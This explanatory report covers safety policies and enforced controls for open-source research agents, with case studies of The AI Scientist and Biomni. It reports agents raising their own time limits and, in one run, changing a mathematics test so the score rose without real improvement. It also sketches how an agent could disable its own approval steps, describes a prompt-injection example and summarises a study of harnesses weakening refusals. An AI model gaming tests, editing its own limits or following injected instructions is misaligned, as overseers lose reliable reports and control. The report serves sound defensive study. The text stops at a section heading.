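# Safety policies and enforced controls for open-source research AI agents

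## What research agents are and what it means to enforce a safety rule

A research agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out steps of a research task with tools, instead of only answering questions. Depending on its tools, it may search the literature, write and run code, analyse data, design experiments or draft a paper. Nearly all current research agents use a large language model, a program that produces text, to choose each step. University groups and company laboratories publish many of these agents as open code, which anyone can download, run and change. Other scientists can then check the work and build on it, but the makers lose most of their control over who runs the agent, on what machine and for what purpose. The makers often describe the risks of what they publish, but the release does not necessarily include anything that addresses those risks.

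*Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), counts a system as an autonomous research agent if it executes at least one stage of research and itself selects the next action within that stage. A chatbot that a scientist prompts at every step does not qualify, because the scientist chooses each action. Some agents complete a single stage, such as proposing ideas. Others chain several stages, from idea to written report, and the most autonomous use their results to guide the next experiment.

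This report also covers prototype agents that research groups release for more general work, such as browsing the web or rewriting their own code, because they reach the public the same way and anyone who downloads one takes on similar risks. It does not cover finished commercial agents, though their documentation is sometimes the clearest illustration of a control.

### One run, step by step

A language model on its own only returns text. The harness is the set of prompts, tools and software that turns the model into an agent. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes the basic cycle, in which the agent receives a prompt, calls the model, executes an action, observes the result and repeats. The harness does not include the model's weights (the numbers produced by training) or the environment in which the agent acts.

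Suppose a chemist asks an agent whether a published method for predicting solubility still works on a new set of compounds. A request can itself lead to harm if it asks for something dangerous, or if it asks for something harmless so vaguely that the agent fills the gaps badly. The harness adds standing instructions and any notes from earlier sessions, then sends everything to the model, which returns a plan to find the paper, fetch its code, run it on the new data, and compare the errors. A plan may contain a hazardous procedure, or a shortcut such as tuning the method on the data meant to test it.

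To make a tool call, the model writes a short structured text that names a tool and its inputs, such as a search tool and a query, and the harness carries it out. The tool often returns text that a stranger wrote. If a web page contains instructions for AI systems, the model may follow them as though the user had typed them, which security researchers call prompt injection. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a documentation page for the company's coding agent Codex, gives the example of a bug report containing a command that sends the description of the user's latest code change to an attacker's server.

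Then the model writes a script and the harness runs it on a real machine, usually with the chemist's own privileges. The script can therefore read or delete whatever the chemist can, fill a disk or open a network connection. A participant in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build software-engineering agents, recalled an agent that launched several thousand sub-agents. The sub-agents lost their instructions from their working context and deleted the user's home directory.

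The script's output goes back to the model, which bases its next step on it. If nobody checks the output at this point, a wrong number or a false report of success carries over into every later step. The cycle continues until the model marks the task as finished or the harness stops it. Without a cap on time or spending, an agent can repeat a costly mistake for hours.

### What a release contains, and what the makers keep

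A release is the code, prompts, tools, model weights, data or hosted service that makers publish for others to run or change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) arranges the ways of sharing a model on a scale from fully closed to fully open, with hosted applications, programming interfaces and restricted downloads in between. Makers lose some control with each step toward fully open. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts a model can monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, revoke access, update safeguards and shut the model down. The developer can do none of these things with a copy that someone has downloaded.

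| What the makers publish | What others can do | What the makers still control |
|---|---|---|
| A paper without code | Try to rebuild the agent from the description | Whether and when to release the rest |
| A hosted service | Send requests | Access, request limits, monitoring, updates, shutdown |
| Code, prompts and tools | Run, edit and republish the agent | Later versions in their own repository, but not existing copies |
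| Model weights | Run the model offline and retrain it | Later versions and the licence terms, but not existing copies |
| Data and execution traces (records of an agent's steps, tool calls and results) | Check a run, or reuse the contents | Only what they leave out before publication |

Among the 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with code and 71% with prompts, but only 38% with execution traces or the random seeds needed to repeat a run. Many such harnesses have no model of their own and call one that a company hosts. The company can cut off an abusive account, but the agent's makers cannot. If the user switches the agent to a model with downloadable weights, the company can no longer do so either.

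Open release is also irreversible. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese model developer Z.AI, points out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back, and that a later fix reaches only those users who choose to install it. Both points also apply to code.

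Makers who want to keep some control can use a staged release, which opens access in steps, or to selected users first, as evidence of safety accumulates. Z.AI had vetted security partners test its model GLM-5.3 first, then broadened access, and released the weights last. Makers can also attach a behavioural-use licence, which permits use only under stated conditions of conduct. This is easier than staging a release, but harder to enforce. Tse and colleagues note that such conditions often disappear when people modify a model and upload it again.

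### From a warning to a limit

An agent with a network connection may leak data, fetch malicious code or interfere with somebody else's machine. Makers can respond to this risk at four levels, which differ in how much they leave to the user.

The weakest response is a statement that the agent may misuse the internet. An impact statement is a longer written account of a work's possible benefits and harms. The ethics statement in *AIM* (2026), a paper on automated research, is a typical example. It warns that research agents generate and run code, which carries risks such as insecure programs, and reports that the authors ran their own experiments in isolated containers. This is useful to readers, but it does not by itself isolate anyone else's runs.

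An instruction tells the user what to do, such as running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and computing resources a program can reach. The AI Scientist's developers, whose early agent goes from idea to finished paper, gave this sort of advice. *AI Agents on the FASRC Clusters*, guidance from one of Harvard's research computing groups, also recommends a sandbox or container "where possible". The protection then depends on the user's time, skill and patience. Instructions to the agent belong on this level too. Gertler and colleagues explain that a line in the prompt forbidding internet use is context for the model, not an enforced permission rule.

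A default is the setting a user gets without changing anything. In Codex's cloud version, internet access is off by default while the agent works, although the setup scripts that run beforehand have full access. The user can switch it on for every site or for a list of approved domains, and users often will, because research code needs packages and data from elsewhere. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that even systems that start by denying everything become more permissive as approvals accumulate during a session, and that users later forget which restrictions they have relaxed.

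A limit is a setting that neither the agent nor the user can lift. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes limits from defaults in Codex. A company's administrators can set defaults that employees may change during a session and requirements that employees cannot override. One such requirement blocks live web search even in sessions with otherwise full access. This requirement is an enforced control, meaning a technical or institutional mechanism that blocks, limits or records an action whether or not the agent or user cooperates.

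An agent "cannot" do something only while the limit holds, and whoever administers the place where the limit is set can remove it. A student can remove limits set on a personal laptop, for example, but can't change a university cluster's firewall. Limits can also lapse. If Codex has no valid stored copy of the requirements that an organisation keeps on OpenAI's servers, and fails to fetch them, it continues without them. An agent with write access to its own configuration may also be able to weaken its own limits. Gertler and colleagues sketch a sequence in which an agent loosens a test, then gives a new tool permission to write, and then disables the approval step that governed the tool.

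Enforced controls take several forms, and one does not replace another. An approval gate makes the agent wait for a person to allow an action, and it operates within the sandbox's boundary. A perfectly isolated agent can still wipe the project folder, and an approval gate cannot stop a process that has already escaped the sandbox. A guardrail checks an agent's inputs, plans, tool calls or outputs and can refuse or stop them. *SciTrace* (2026), a safety design for scientific agents, has one check at each transition between research stages and another before every tool call. Resource caps are cruder but leave less to interpretation. In *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), which describes agents that run studies with human participants, the coding agent sets a time limit for its own scripts, up to a fixed maximum.

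How reliable a guardrail is depends on what it has to judge. A program can block all network traffic without understanding any of it, but to block harmful searches, something has to decide which searches are harmful, and this is often another language model. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper on agent guardrails, gives fallible judgement as one reason why older results about monitoring programs do not carry over directly. Another is that some actions have effects outside the computer that nobody can reverse. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) notes that stricter rules may also stop harmless but unusual work.

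### Accidents, carelessness and malice

How much each level helps depends on who or what causes the harm. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) separates reckless use, which comes from misguided or uninformed actions, from deliberate misuse. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes intentional from unintentional harm, and adds the case of people who deploy an immature system without understanding its shortcomings.

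Accidents can happen even to sensible users. If the agent's script tries to contact the wrong server, a statement will not stop it, and an instruction helps only if the user followed it. A closed default or a limit will block the connection without anyone having to notice. Careless users skip the instructions, so they depend on the default, and if they switch it off to get a download working, only a limit still protects them.

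Malicious users can ignore the warning, change the default and delete any check in their own copy of open code. A limit in a place they do not control, such as a hosted model or a cluster's network, can still stop them. They do not need to be skilled, because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a capable team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result for everyone else. Their framework still recommends add-on safeguards that anyone can disable, because these prevent accidental misuse and deter unsophisticated attackers. A removable check is therefore worth having, as long as its makers do not present it as protection against a determined adversary.

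### Where someone can still apply a rule

An enforcement point is a place where someone can still apply a rule. For research agents, the main ones are the code, the model provider, the computing cluster, the university, the funder, the conference and the law.

Developers choose an agent's defaults and build sandboxes and gates into its code, but they lose control of a copy once someone downloads it. The provider of a hosted model receives every request the agent sends to that model and can refuse the request or close the account, but it sees little of what a script does afterwards on the user's machine.

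The staff of a computing cluster are better placed for that. The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* bans agents that act repeatedly, without individual human approval, until they reach an objective. One of its examples is an agent that modifies code, executes it, evaluates the results and repeats, which is roughly how a research agent normally works. Under the policy, safeguards that exist only in prompts do not count as human oversight, and staff may terminate offending jobs immediately. *Acceptable Use & Etiquette*, from Purdue University's computing centre RCAC, allows agents but requires any substantial computation to go through the cluster's job scheduler with an explicit time limit. Arizona's ban is stricter on paper, but it works only as an instruction until someone notices a violation, whereas a scheduler ends a job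 at its time limit even if nobody is monitoring it.

Universities, funders and conferences can influence what people do, but they don't control the running program. A university can require a review before a group publishes an agent, and can discipline those who ignore the requirement. A funder can require a safety policy as a condition of funding. A conference can refuse a paper, though by then the code may have been public for months. The law can be enforced against people with no tie to any of these institutions, provided its definitions cover the agent and some authority pursues the case. Srikumar and colleagues warn that when many parties are involved, each can assume that another has dealt with the problem.

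### The minimum contents of a safety policy

A safety policy is a commitment that names the risks, the controls, who is responsible, how the makers test the controls and what happens when they fail. An impact statement can stop after the risks. For network access, a minimal policy might contain the following:

- Risks: the agent may send private data out, download malicious code or reach machines unrelated to the task.
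- Controls: the agent's scripts run in a container that can reach only a short list of domains, and the harness logs every connection in a file that the agent cannot alter.
- Owner: a named person maintains the list, receives reports and has the authority to halt a release.
- Tests: before each release, someone runs a script inside the container that tries to reach a forbidden address, and publication waits until the attempt fails.
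- Incident response: the policy gives an address for reports, says who stops affected runs and who warns other users, and requires the team to keep the execution traces.
- Conditions for withdrawal: an escape from the container, for example, obliges the makers to take down the affected version until they have fixed and retested it.

Test results can become outdated, so Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the relevant tests whenever a model's training, tools or mode of release changes materially. Tests should also be repeated when a harness gains a new tool. Incident response depends on records because an agent's actions can be hard to reconstruct afterwards. The University of Arizona expects researchers to help its staff reconstruct them.

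Openness weakens withdrawal more than any other item. The makers of a hosted agent can switch it off, but existing copies of an open agent keep working even if its makers take down the repository, publish a warning and cancel any access keys they have issued. For that reason, Tse and colleagues want developers to hold back open models at a lower threshold of dangerous capability than hosted ones, and to suspend publication when a model exceeds a limit they set in advance.

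## The AI Scientist: from written warnings to containers

The AI Scientist is an open research agent that takes a topic, runs its own experiments and writes a paper. Sakana AI, a research company in Tokyo, released the first version in August 2024 and the second in April 2025, both with partners at the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia. An article in *Nature* covered both versions in March 2026, and in October 2026 Sakana released a third, called The Agentic Scientist. The developers wrote about risk with every release, so the series shows how far their warnings became working controls. Over two years, protection against runaway code was at first left to users as advice and was later built into the system, while protection against misuse of the finished papers changed much less.

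### Runaway scripts in 2024

The first version needs a template, a small working program on a topic such as training a simple language model. The agent proposes variations on it, edits the code, runs the experiments, writes up the results and reviews its own paper, without anyone approving the individual steps. Each paper costs roughly $15.

*The AI Scientist* (2024), the paper released with the code, describes what happened when the agent ran programs it had written. In one run, the agent added a system call that made the experiment script relaunch itself, so Python processes multiplied until someone intervened manually. In another, it saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model in training) after every update, using nearly a terabyte of storage. It occasionally imported unfamiliar libraries. When experiments ran over the time limit, it sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead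 of making the experiment faster.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a later paper that reproduces some of these code changes, shows the agent raising the limit from two hours to four after running into it. This was not necessarily defiance. The developers' account does not make clear whether the prompt had mentioned the limit, and an agent that saw only a timeout message could have taken the number for another setting to fix. In either case, a time limit is enforced only if the agent cannot edit the part of the system that contains it.

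*AI Finds A Way* also calls the environment a controlled sandbox. The developers' 2024 phrase, "minimal direct sandboxing", seems more accurate, because ordinary sandbox limits on processes and storage would have stopped both the relaunching script and the buildup of checkpoints early on.

The developers recommend running the agent in a strict sandbox: a container, no internet access except to the academic search engine Semantic Scholar, and limits on storage. Sakana AI's announcement of the release, which presents the incidents as "bloopers", also names sandboxing as the way to mitigate them. The released code imposed none of these restrictions, but it did include a timeout, which *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) puts at 7,200 seconds per experiment. *Sakana AI Scientist (v1)*, an entry in a catalogue of research agents, lists containment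 as the user's responsibility.

Developers can make this kind of advice the default. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a system that runs every experiment in its own container and deletes the container afterwards. By default, the container has network access while it installs packages and fetches data, but loses it before the experiment script starts. A separate check scans the script for forbidden commands, including the system call used in the 2024 relaunches.

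| Control | The AI Scientist, August 2024 | AutoResearchClaw, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Recommended to the user | Used for every experiment |
| Restricted internet | Recommended to the user | Off during the experiment, unless the user picks another policy |
| Storage limit | Recommended to the user | Memory cap of 8 GB, but no disk cap among the listed limits |
| Time limit | 7,200 seconds per experiment | 300 to 600 seconds by default, adjustable |

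AutoResearchClaw's listed limits might still let an agent fill a disk, and a list of forbidden commands catches only the ones its makers thought of. But most of the protection is on by default, so even a careless user gets it.

The developers of The AI Scientist also saw benefits in the lack of guardrails. They had forgotten to create an output folder in one of their templates, and the agent fixed the error in every run that produced a paper. It also made unexpected plots that they found interesting. These benefits are a reason not to dictate how an agent edits its experiment code, but a weak argument against isolation, since the agent could have done both inside a container.

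*The AI Scientist* also warns that the agent could order experiments from an automated biology laboratory and create a dangerous virus without its overseer intending it, or could write malware. However, the agent ranks its ideas by scoring them for interest, novelty and feasibility, and it does not score them for harm. The danger was remote with the original templates because they covered only three small machine-learning topics, but users can write new templates.

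### Peer review with permission

The second version writes its code from scratch, without a template. It tries many variants of an experiment in parallel and looks for data on Hugging Face, a public repository to which anyone can upload. According to Lu and colleagues, the system runs each generated script immediately in a Python interpreter. Each attempt gets at most an hour, and *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) reports a 15-hour limit for producing a whole paper.

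These additions made the 2024 advice on internet access out of date. A container that can reach only Semantic Scholar would block the dataset downloads, so users have to permit more sites or fetch the data beforehand. Isolation was still left to users, through an instruction in the repository's README to run the system in a sandbox such as a Docker container. The paper's section on limitations and ethics is about a different risk, AI-written papers entering the scientific record.

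To find out whether such papers could pass peer review, the team submitted three of them to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. The controls on this experiment were thorough:

- The University of British Columbia's behavioural research ethics board approved the study, in which the reviewers were the human participants.
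- The conference's leadership and the workshop's organisers agreed to it beforehand. As Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) explains, the team and the organisers settled on three papers, out of 43 submissions in total, to avoid overburdening the reviewers.
- The reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones, and they could opt out of reviewing them.
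- The team committed in advance to withdrawing all three papers whatever the reviewers decided, and to keeping them off the conference's public review site.

Yamada and colleagues also picked three of about forty generated ideas, had the system write several complete papers on each, and submitted the best without editing the text or code. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average above the workshop's acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as planned. It would probably have been accepted, but this isn't certain because the organisers knew it would be withdrawn and skipped their final review. The workshop was also not very selective, accepting about 70% of submissions.

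The team examined the successful paper's code and found an overlap of about 57% between the training data and the test data, which could seriously distort the results. The reviewers' main criticisms, as Yamada and colleagues summarise them, instead concerned the motivation for the method, the single type of network, and the narrow range of tasks. Peer review at a workshop is therefore not a dependable check on what such an agent produces, and somebody has to inspect the code.

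These controls applied only to the authors. The ethics board approved their study, and the promise to withdraw covered their three papers. Sakana published the code in April 2025, and anyone who downloads it can generate a paper and send it to any conference without consulting a board, warning a reviewer or withdrawing anything. A user's university might have an ethics board, but the board would probably not treat an ordinary submission as research on human participants.

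The developers could have built part of the protocol into the program. For example, it could have printed a notice on every page, or withheld the final file until the user confirmed that they would disclose its origin. Even a step that users could remove would remind those who hadn't thought about disclosure.

The *Nature* article of March 2026 lists a broader range of risks. Lu and colleagues warn that automated papers could overwhelm peer review, inflate researchers' credentials, use other people's ideas without credit and eliminate scientists' jobs, and that agents could carry out unethical or dangerous experiments. The main text describes the withdrawal protocol in some detail. It links to the public code of both versions but gives no advice on how to run it safely.

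### Containers and audits in 2026

*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a different design. Several ready-made coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, work at the same time under a controller that passes results from one stage to the next. The investigation runs for a fixed number of research cycles, which the paper describes as containerised. In each cycle, one agent writes a hypothesis, a plan and a set of criteria called rubrics. A second agent then tests the idea in its own workspace, with a fixed limit on evaluations.

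The software enforces some of the boundaries between stages, while others are only written instructions to the agents. The ideation stage is "read-only" in that the protocol instructs the agent to study earlier work without running experiments or changing anything. The software itself rejects ideas with missing required fields and, at a later stage, any proposed analysis that would alter the program under study.

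The system also audits its own papers. The agent that writes the manuscript must map its claims to the data behind them, and automatic checks test whether these links exist. A separate audit agent then examines a read-only copy of the files and flags numbers, comparisons or conclusions that go beyond the data or contradict them. The writing agent must revise whatever fails.

These audits are meant to catch false results, which a container does not prevent. But Lange and colleagues report a problem that got past the system's checks. The agent's task was to improve how a language model is trained to solve mathematics problems. In two of three runs that paired the model Kimi K3 with a harness called Pi, the agent also changed the test. The original test gave the trained model one attempt at each question, but the agent's version took the most common answer from several attempts, which raised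 the score without improving the training. Neither the scoring program nor the rubrics flagged the change, and the researchers found it only when they later reviewed the programs by hand.

The authors compare this with the time-limit edits of 2024 and attribute it to a gap in the specification. The prompt was to improve training, but nobody had written that the test must stay the same. Codex, given the same task, made the opposite mistake by following the prompt so strictly that it never tuned its settings after changing the algorithm. An instruction that works with one model may therefore fail with another.

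Adding more rubrics would help only to a limited extent, because a new program replaces a worker's previous best if it is correct and scores higher, even if it fails some rubrics. It would be safer for the harness to test the trained model itself, with a copy of the test that the agent cannot touch.

People still also had to correct the text. Researchers used a development version of the system to help produce a paper on an unusual way of training neural networks. The artificial-life conference ALIFE accepted the paper in 2026. Before submitting it, the researchers removed several citations that did not support the claims attached to them. They also changed a statement that one method "significantly exceeds" another to say that the two perform on a par.

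Lange and colleagues write that responsible deployment requires sandboxed execution, provenance for generated code and text, disclosure of what the agents contributed, watermarks on generated papers, and people who are accountable for safety and the final claims. Provenance is the best developed of these because the system keeps logs and maps claims to data. Sandboxing is part of the design, but they mention one check that applies "in containerized runs", which suggests the system can also run without containers. The writing process they describe has no step that adds a watermark or disclosure statement, so both appear to depend on the user.

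It is also unclear how much of the internet the containers can reach. The paper does not list permitted sites, and it reports that the agents repeatedly used general web access while investigating ideas. Such access goes far beyond what the 2024 advice allowed and leaves room for prompt injection and data leaks even inside a container. Before using the code, a research group should check in its configuration whether containers are on by default, and test which addresses they can reach.

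### Licences and the duty to disclose

A container cannot stop someone from submitting an AI-written paper as their own work. The developers have said since 2024 that people must label papers and reviews that are substantially AI-generated, and they later added a similar requirement to a licence.

Sources disagree about the licence for the first version of The AI Scientist. Ecosyste.ms, an index of public code repositories, recorded it in December 2024 as Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that lets people use, change and redistribute code for any purpose without having to disclose that AI wrote a paper. Lu and colleagues still gave Apache 2.0 for both versions in March 2026, but two months later *Sakana AI Scientist (v1)* listed the first version under a licence not approved by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely used definition of open source.

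The README of the second version's repository names The AI Scientist Source Code License, which Sakana adapted from an existing template. The licence requires users to disclose the use of AI clearly and prominently in any resulting manuscript. It seems likely that Sakana changed the terms while the *Nature* article was in preparation and that nobody updated the article. For the 2026 version, Lange and colleagues call the code open source but don't name a licence in the main text, so users need to read the licence file that comes with the code.

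The template comes from Responsible AI Licenses, an initiative that writes behavioural-use licences for AI developers. Its *AI Pubs RAIL Licenses* offers a set for the code and models that accompany research papers. The open licences in this set let people redistribute modified copies as long as those copies keep the restrictions. Under the terms reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Responsible AI Source Code License v1.1* (2022), people accept the licence by accessing or using the software, without signing anything.

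Nothing in the program checks whether the user complies with the terms. If a user breaks them, the copyright holder can argue that the user no longer has permission to use the code, demand a correction and, if necessary, sue. Sakana would first have to learn that its agent wrote the paper, which is difficult if the author hides this, and then show that the author's copy was subject to the new terms. A reviewer or conference that received the paper would normally have no rights under the licence.

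The need to show which license terms apply could be a serious obstacle to enforcing the disclosure clause. The first version was released under Apache 2.0, which grants irrevocable permission to those who comply with it, so Sakana cannot impose a disclosure duty on that code retrospectively. By December 2024, people had made 1,167 forks of it (public copies that others can develop separately). The clause also does not bind someone who rebuilds the agent from the published description without using Sakana's code.

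Even where restrictive terms applied at first, they may get lost in modified copies, as Tse and colleagues observed of models. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) argues that the field still needs tools to track who adopts behavioural-use clauses and who adheres to them. Without such tools, a small company is likely to learn of most violations by chance, if at all.

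A licence also may not be the right place for a disclosure rule. In March 2025, members of an Open Source Initiative mailing list discussed another licence, ModelGo, which requires people who distribute a system's output to say that it may contain AI-generated content. Josh Berkus noted that accepted licences outside AI have no comparable requirement, and asked whether it was compatible with the definition of open source. Riehle (2025), in *Notice requirement for model output*, replied that researchers already have to declare their use of AI when they submit articles, though not necessarily which system they used. If so, the licence mostly repeats a duty that authors already owe to the publisher, who is better placed to act on a breach.

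A watermark could make breaches easier to notice. In March 2026 Sakana AI wrote that it watermarks all of its own papers and recommended that others do the same. This practice does not cover papers that other people generate with Sakana's code. The first two versions of The AI Scientist also write their manuscripts in LaTeX, an editable typesetting format, so a user who wants to hide a paper's origin can delete a visible mark before submitting it. The mark is more useful for honest authors, whose readers might otherwise overlook a line of disclosure in the text. Conferences can refuse a paper that breaks their disclosure rules, but they too depend largely on what authors tell them.

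## Biomni and four other science agents: whether the model's refusals survive

Agents for biology or chemistry can give their users dangerous knowledge, and many of their makers rely on the commercial language model inside to refuse harmful requests. Biomni, a biomedical agent from Stanford University, is a widely used example. In October 2026, three researchers tested whether a model still refuses such requests when it runs inside Biomni or one of four other science agents. In many combinations of model and agent, the model refused much less often.

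### What Biomni can do

Stanford researchers released Biomni in 2025 and published an article on it in *Science* in July 2026. The earlier preprint, *Biomni* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), divides the system into an environment and an agent. The environment contains 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. To find out what the environment needed, the team had a language model read 2,500 recent papers from 25 fields and list the tasks, software and data behind them. Human experts then chose the tools and checked each against a test case.

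The agent selects tools that suit the question, writes a numbered plan, and carries it out by writing and running code in Python, R or Bash (a language for operating-system commands). It revises the plan as results come in. Because the agent acts through code, it is not limited to the 150 tools. If a developer removed a risky tool, the agent could try to write a replacement.

In one trial, a scientist followed, without changes, Biomni's protocol for inserting a piece of DNA into a plasmid (a small ring of DNA), and both of the bacterial colonies tested had the correct sequence. According to epocrates' *Stanford open-source AI agent runs biomedical lab research* (2026), a summary of the *Science* article, the team has also made early links to laboratory instruments. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Scientists Build an AI Lab Partner* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 scientists gave Biomni 100,000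 tasks in its first nine months.

### Isolation for customers, a warning for everyone else

The preprint's limitations concern how well Biomni works. Huang and colleagues write that they tested only some fields, that they may have missed older methods by choosing recent papers, and that the agent struggles with clinical judgement. The preprint has no section on misuse. It describes a "containerized environment" as a way to install many packages together, not as a protection. According to epocrates' summary of the *Science* article, the makers stress that a scientist must verify the results because they can be plausible but wrong.

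The code repository, snap-stanford's *Biomni*, is more direct about security. In a September 2026 copy of its README, the makers warn that Biomni runs model-written code "with full system privileges" and can reach files, the network and system commands. They advise users to isolate it "in production" and to be careful with sensitive data and passwords, but Biomni runs without isolation by default. Scripps AI Enablement's *Biomni*, an entry in a catalogue of research agents, also lists execution with system privileges as the default.

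The README's other defaults are mixed. A 600-second timeout limits long runs, though users can raise it. The optional web interface accepts connections from other machines unless the user restricts it to their own, and it requires an access code only if the user turns that feature on. The default code is printed in the README. On a shared network without a suitable firewall, a stranger could therefore open the page and have the agent run code on the owner's computer. Restricting the interface takes one setting and would have been a safer default.

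Biomni's hosted version has better isolation. Phylo, which the team founded in 2025, runs it as Biomni Lab. According to Phylo's *FAQ*, each session starts a sandbox containing only that user's folder. Zixin Huang (2026), in *Agent-managed sandboxes for scientific workloads*, describes a later change that lets the agent create and delete sandboxes itself. These sandboxes share one file system, so a mistake in one can still damage files that another needs, but the agent never has to run on the scientist's own machine. Phylo describes the open version as a "community edition" for people who want to host and customise it themselves. These users have to build their own isolation.

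Users of the hosted platform can also review the plan and intervene at any time, according to Stanford HAI. This is weaker than an approval gate unless the agent has to wait for the user's answer.

Universities can add controls when they host the open version, but they may also make users responsible for the risks. Charles University's *Biomni Web on Chimera*, a guide to the service on one of its computing clusters, warns that the agent sends tasks, uploaded files and intermediate results to the model provider, and that users are personally responsible for anything the agent does. Users need their own Anthropic or OpenAI key because the service does not yet work with the university's gateway for model requests. The university therefore cannot use that gateway to record or filter the agent's requests.

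### Why developers expect the model to refuse

Neither the preprint nor the README describes a check that would stop Biomni from helping with a dangerous request. A developer might think a check unnecessary because the agent would seem to inherit the model provider's protections. Commercial providers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and some also run filters that block them before the model answers. The harness uses the same provider and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

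An agent's harness changes the text that the model receives and may split one request into many calls. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) notes that simple rewording and longer conversations can each weaken refusals. A harness may do both without anyone intending harm.

### One model, with and without its harness

To test this, Lee and colleagues gave the same harmful requests to a model on its own and inside an agent. They used Biomni and four other agents: STELLA, which is also for biomedical research; CACTUS and ChemToolAgent, which connect a model to chemistry tools; and DrugAgent, in which several agents cooperate to write programs for drug discovery. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-6-Luna.

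The 50 requests came from an existing safety benchmark and asked for ways to make chemical compounds more harmful. The researchers submitted each request three times directly, three times with a scientific role, and three times with a rewording known to weaken refusals. They also ran an adaptive attack, in which a program revises the request after reading the system's replies, and kept the three best attempts from each search. An attack on a request counted as successful if at least one of the three answers was harmful. Three AI judges, all based on GPT-5.5, assessed the answers.

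The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests for which a system gives a harmful answer. The effect of the harness is the difference between two such rates:

ΔASR = ASR of the agent − ASR of the base model

GPT-5.2 on its own gave a harmful answer to 1 of the 50 direct requests (2%). Inside Biomni, it gave one to 12 (24%). Each request changes the rate by 2 percentage points, so small differences mean little. The rates would also be lower with only one attempt per request, averaging 16% for Biomni and 1.3% for the model alone.

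The subtraction separates weaknesses the model already had from those that appear with the harness, but it can make a dangerous agent look acceptable. The adaptive attack succeeded 56% of the time against GPT-5.2 alone and 58% of the time against GPT-5.2 inside DrugAgent. The harness added 2 points, but the agent still gave harmful answers to more than half of the requests. Anyone judging whether an agent is safe enough to release needs both the difference and the agent's total rate.

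### How often the refusals failed

Each cell in this table of results from Lee and colleagues gives the attack success rate for direct requests, followed by the rate under the adaptive attack.

| System | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2% / 56% | 4% / 2% | 10% / 10% | 4% / 2% |
| CACTUS | 4% / 36% | 8% / 60% | 14% / 66% | 2% / 24% |
| ChemToolAgent | 20% / 76% | 8% / 60% | 10% / 42% | 4% / 26% |
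| Biomni | 24% / 76% | 14% / 56% | 8% / 50% | 4% / 28% |
| STELLA | 2% / 62% | 4% / 54% | 8% / 50% | 2% / 30% |
| DrugAgent | 72% / 58% | 50% / 38% | 28% / 28% | 4% / 8% |

The rises on direct requests are the most troubling for ordinary use because those requests involved no trickery. GPT-5.2 complied with 2% of direct harmful requests on its own, 20% with ChemToolAgent, 24% with Biomni and 72% with DrugAgent.

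The adaptive attack exposed larger failures in GPT-5.5, succeeding on 2% of requests against the model alone but on 38% to 60% against the five agents. A developer who saw only the base model's result would have concluded that GPT-5.5 resisted this attack almost completely.

Newer models did better on direct requests. No harness raised GPT-6-Luna's rate, and only DrugAgent raised GPT-5.6-Luna's by more than 4 points. But the adaptive attack became more effective against both models inside every harness, reaching 8% to 30% with GPT-6-Luna and 28% to 66% with GPT-5.6-Luna.

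Sometimes the harness made no difference or helped. STELLA never raised the rate on direct requests. CACTUS lowered GPT-5.2's rate under the adaptive attack from 56% to 36%, and it lowered the rate for the known rewording with all four models. So a developer cannot assume that a harness makes a model less safe, either, because the result depends on the combination of harness and model.

### Harmless answers without a refusal

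A low attack success rate does not necessarily mean that the model refused. GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused 46% of direct requests on average when used on its own, but only 8.7% inside DrugAgent. The judges still found very few harmful answers in either case. The keyword search used to count refusals may have missed some, but other answers were probably incomplete or technically wrong. Lee and colleagues warn against relying on such errors for protection, since a more capable model may not make them.

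Greater scientific ability does not explain the failures. On 50 difficult science questions, GPT-5.2 scored 62% alone, 70% inside Biomni and 76% inside STELLA, but only Biomni raised the rate of harmful answers to direct requests. DrugAgent scored 28%, close to chance on a four-choice test, yet had by far the highest rate of harmful answers. Some of those answers may have been chemically wrong. The science test did not cover them, and the AI judges may have missed the errors.

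The researchers also disabled parts of two harnesses, Biomni and STELLA. Under the adaptive attack, disabling Biomni's tools changed GPT-5.5's rate from 56% to 60% and GPT-6-Luna's from 28% to 22%. Disabling STELLA's memory or external tools changed its rates by at most 4 points, but the researchers had to leave its code interpreter on because STELLA needs it to produce an answer. Tool access therefore does not seem to explain most of the rise, at least in these two agents. The instructions, the added context or the repeated model calls may be responsible, but the experiment does not separate them.

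### How far the results extend

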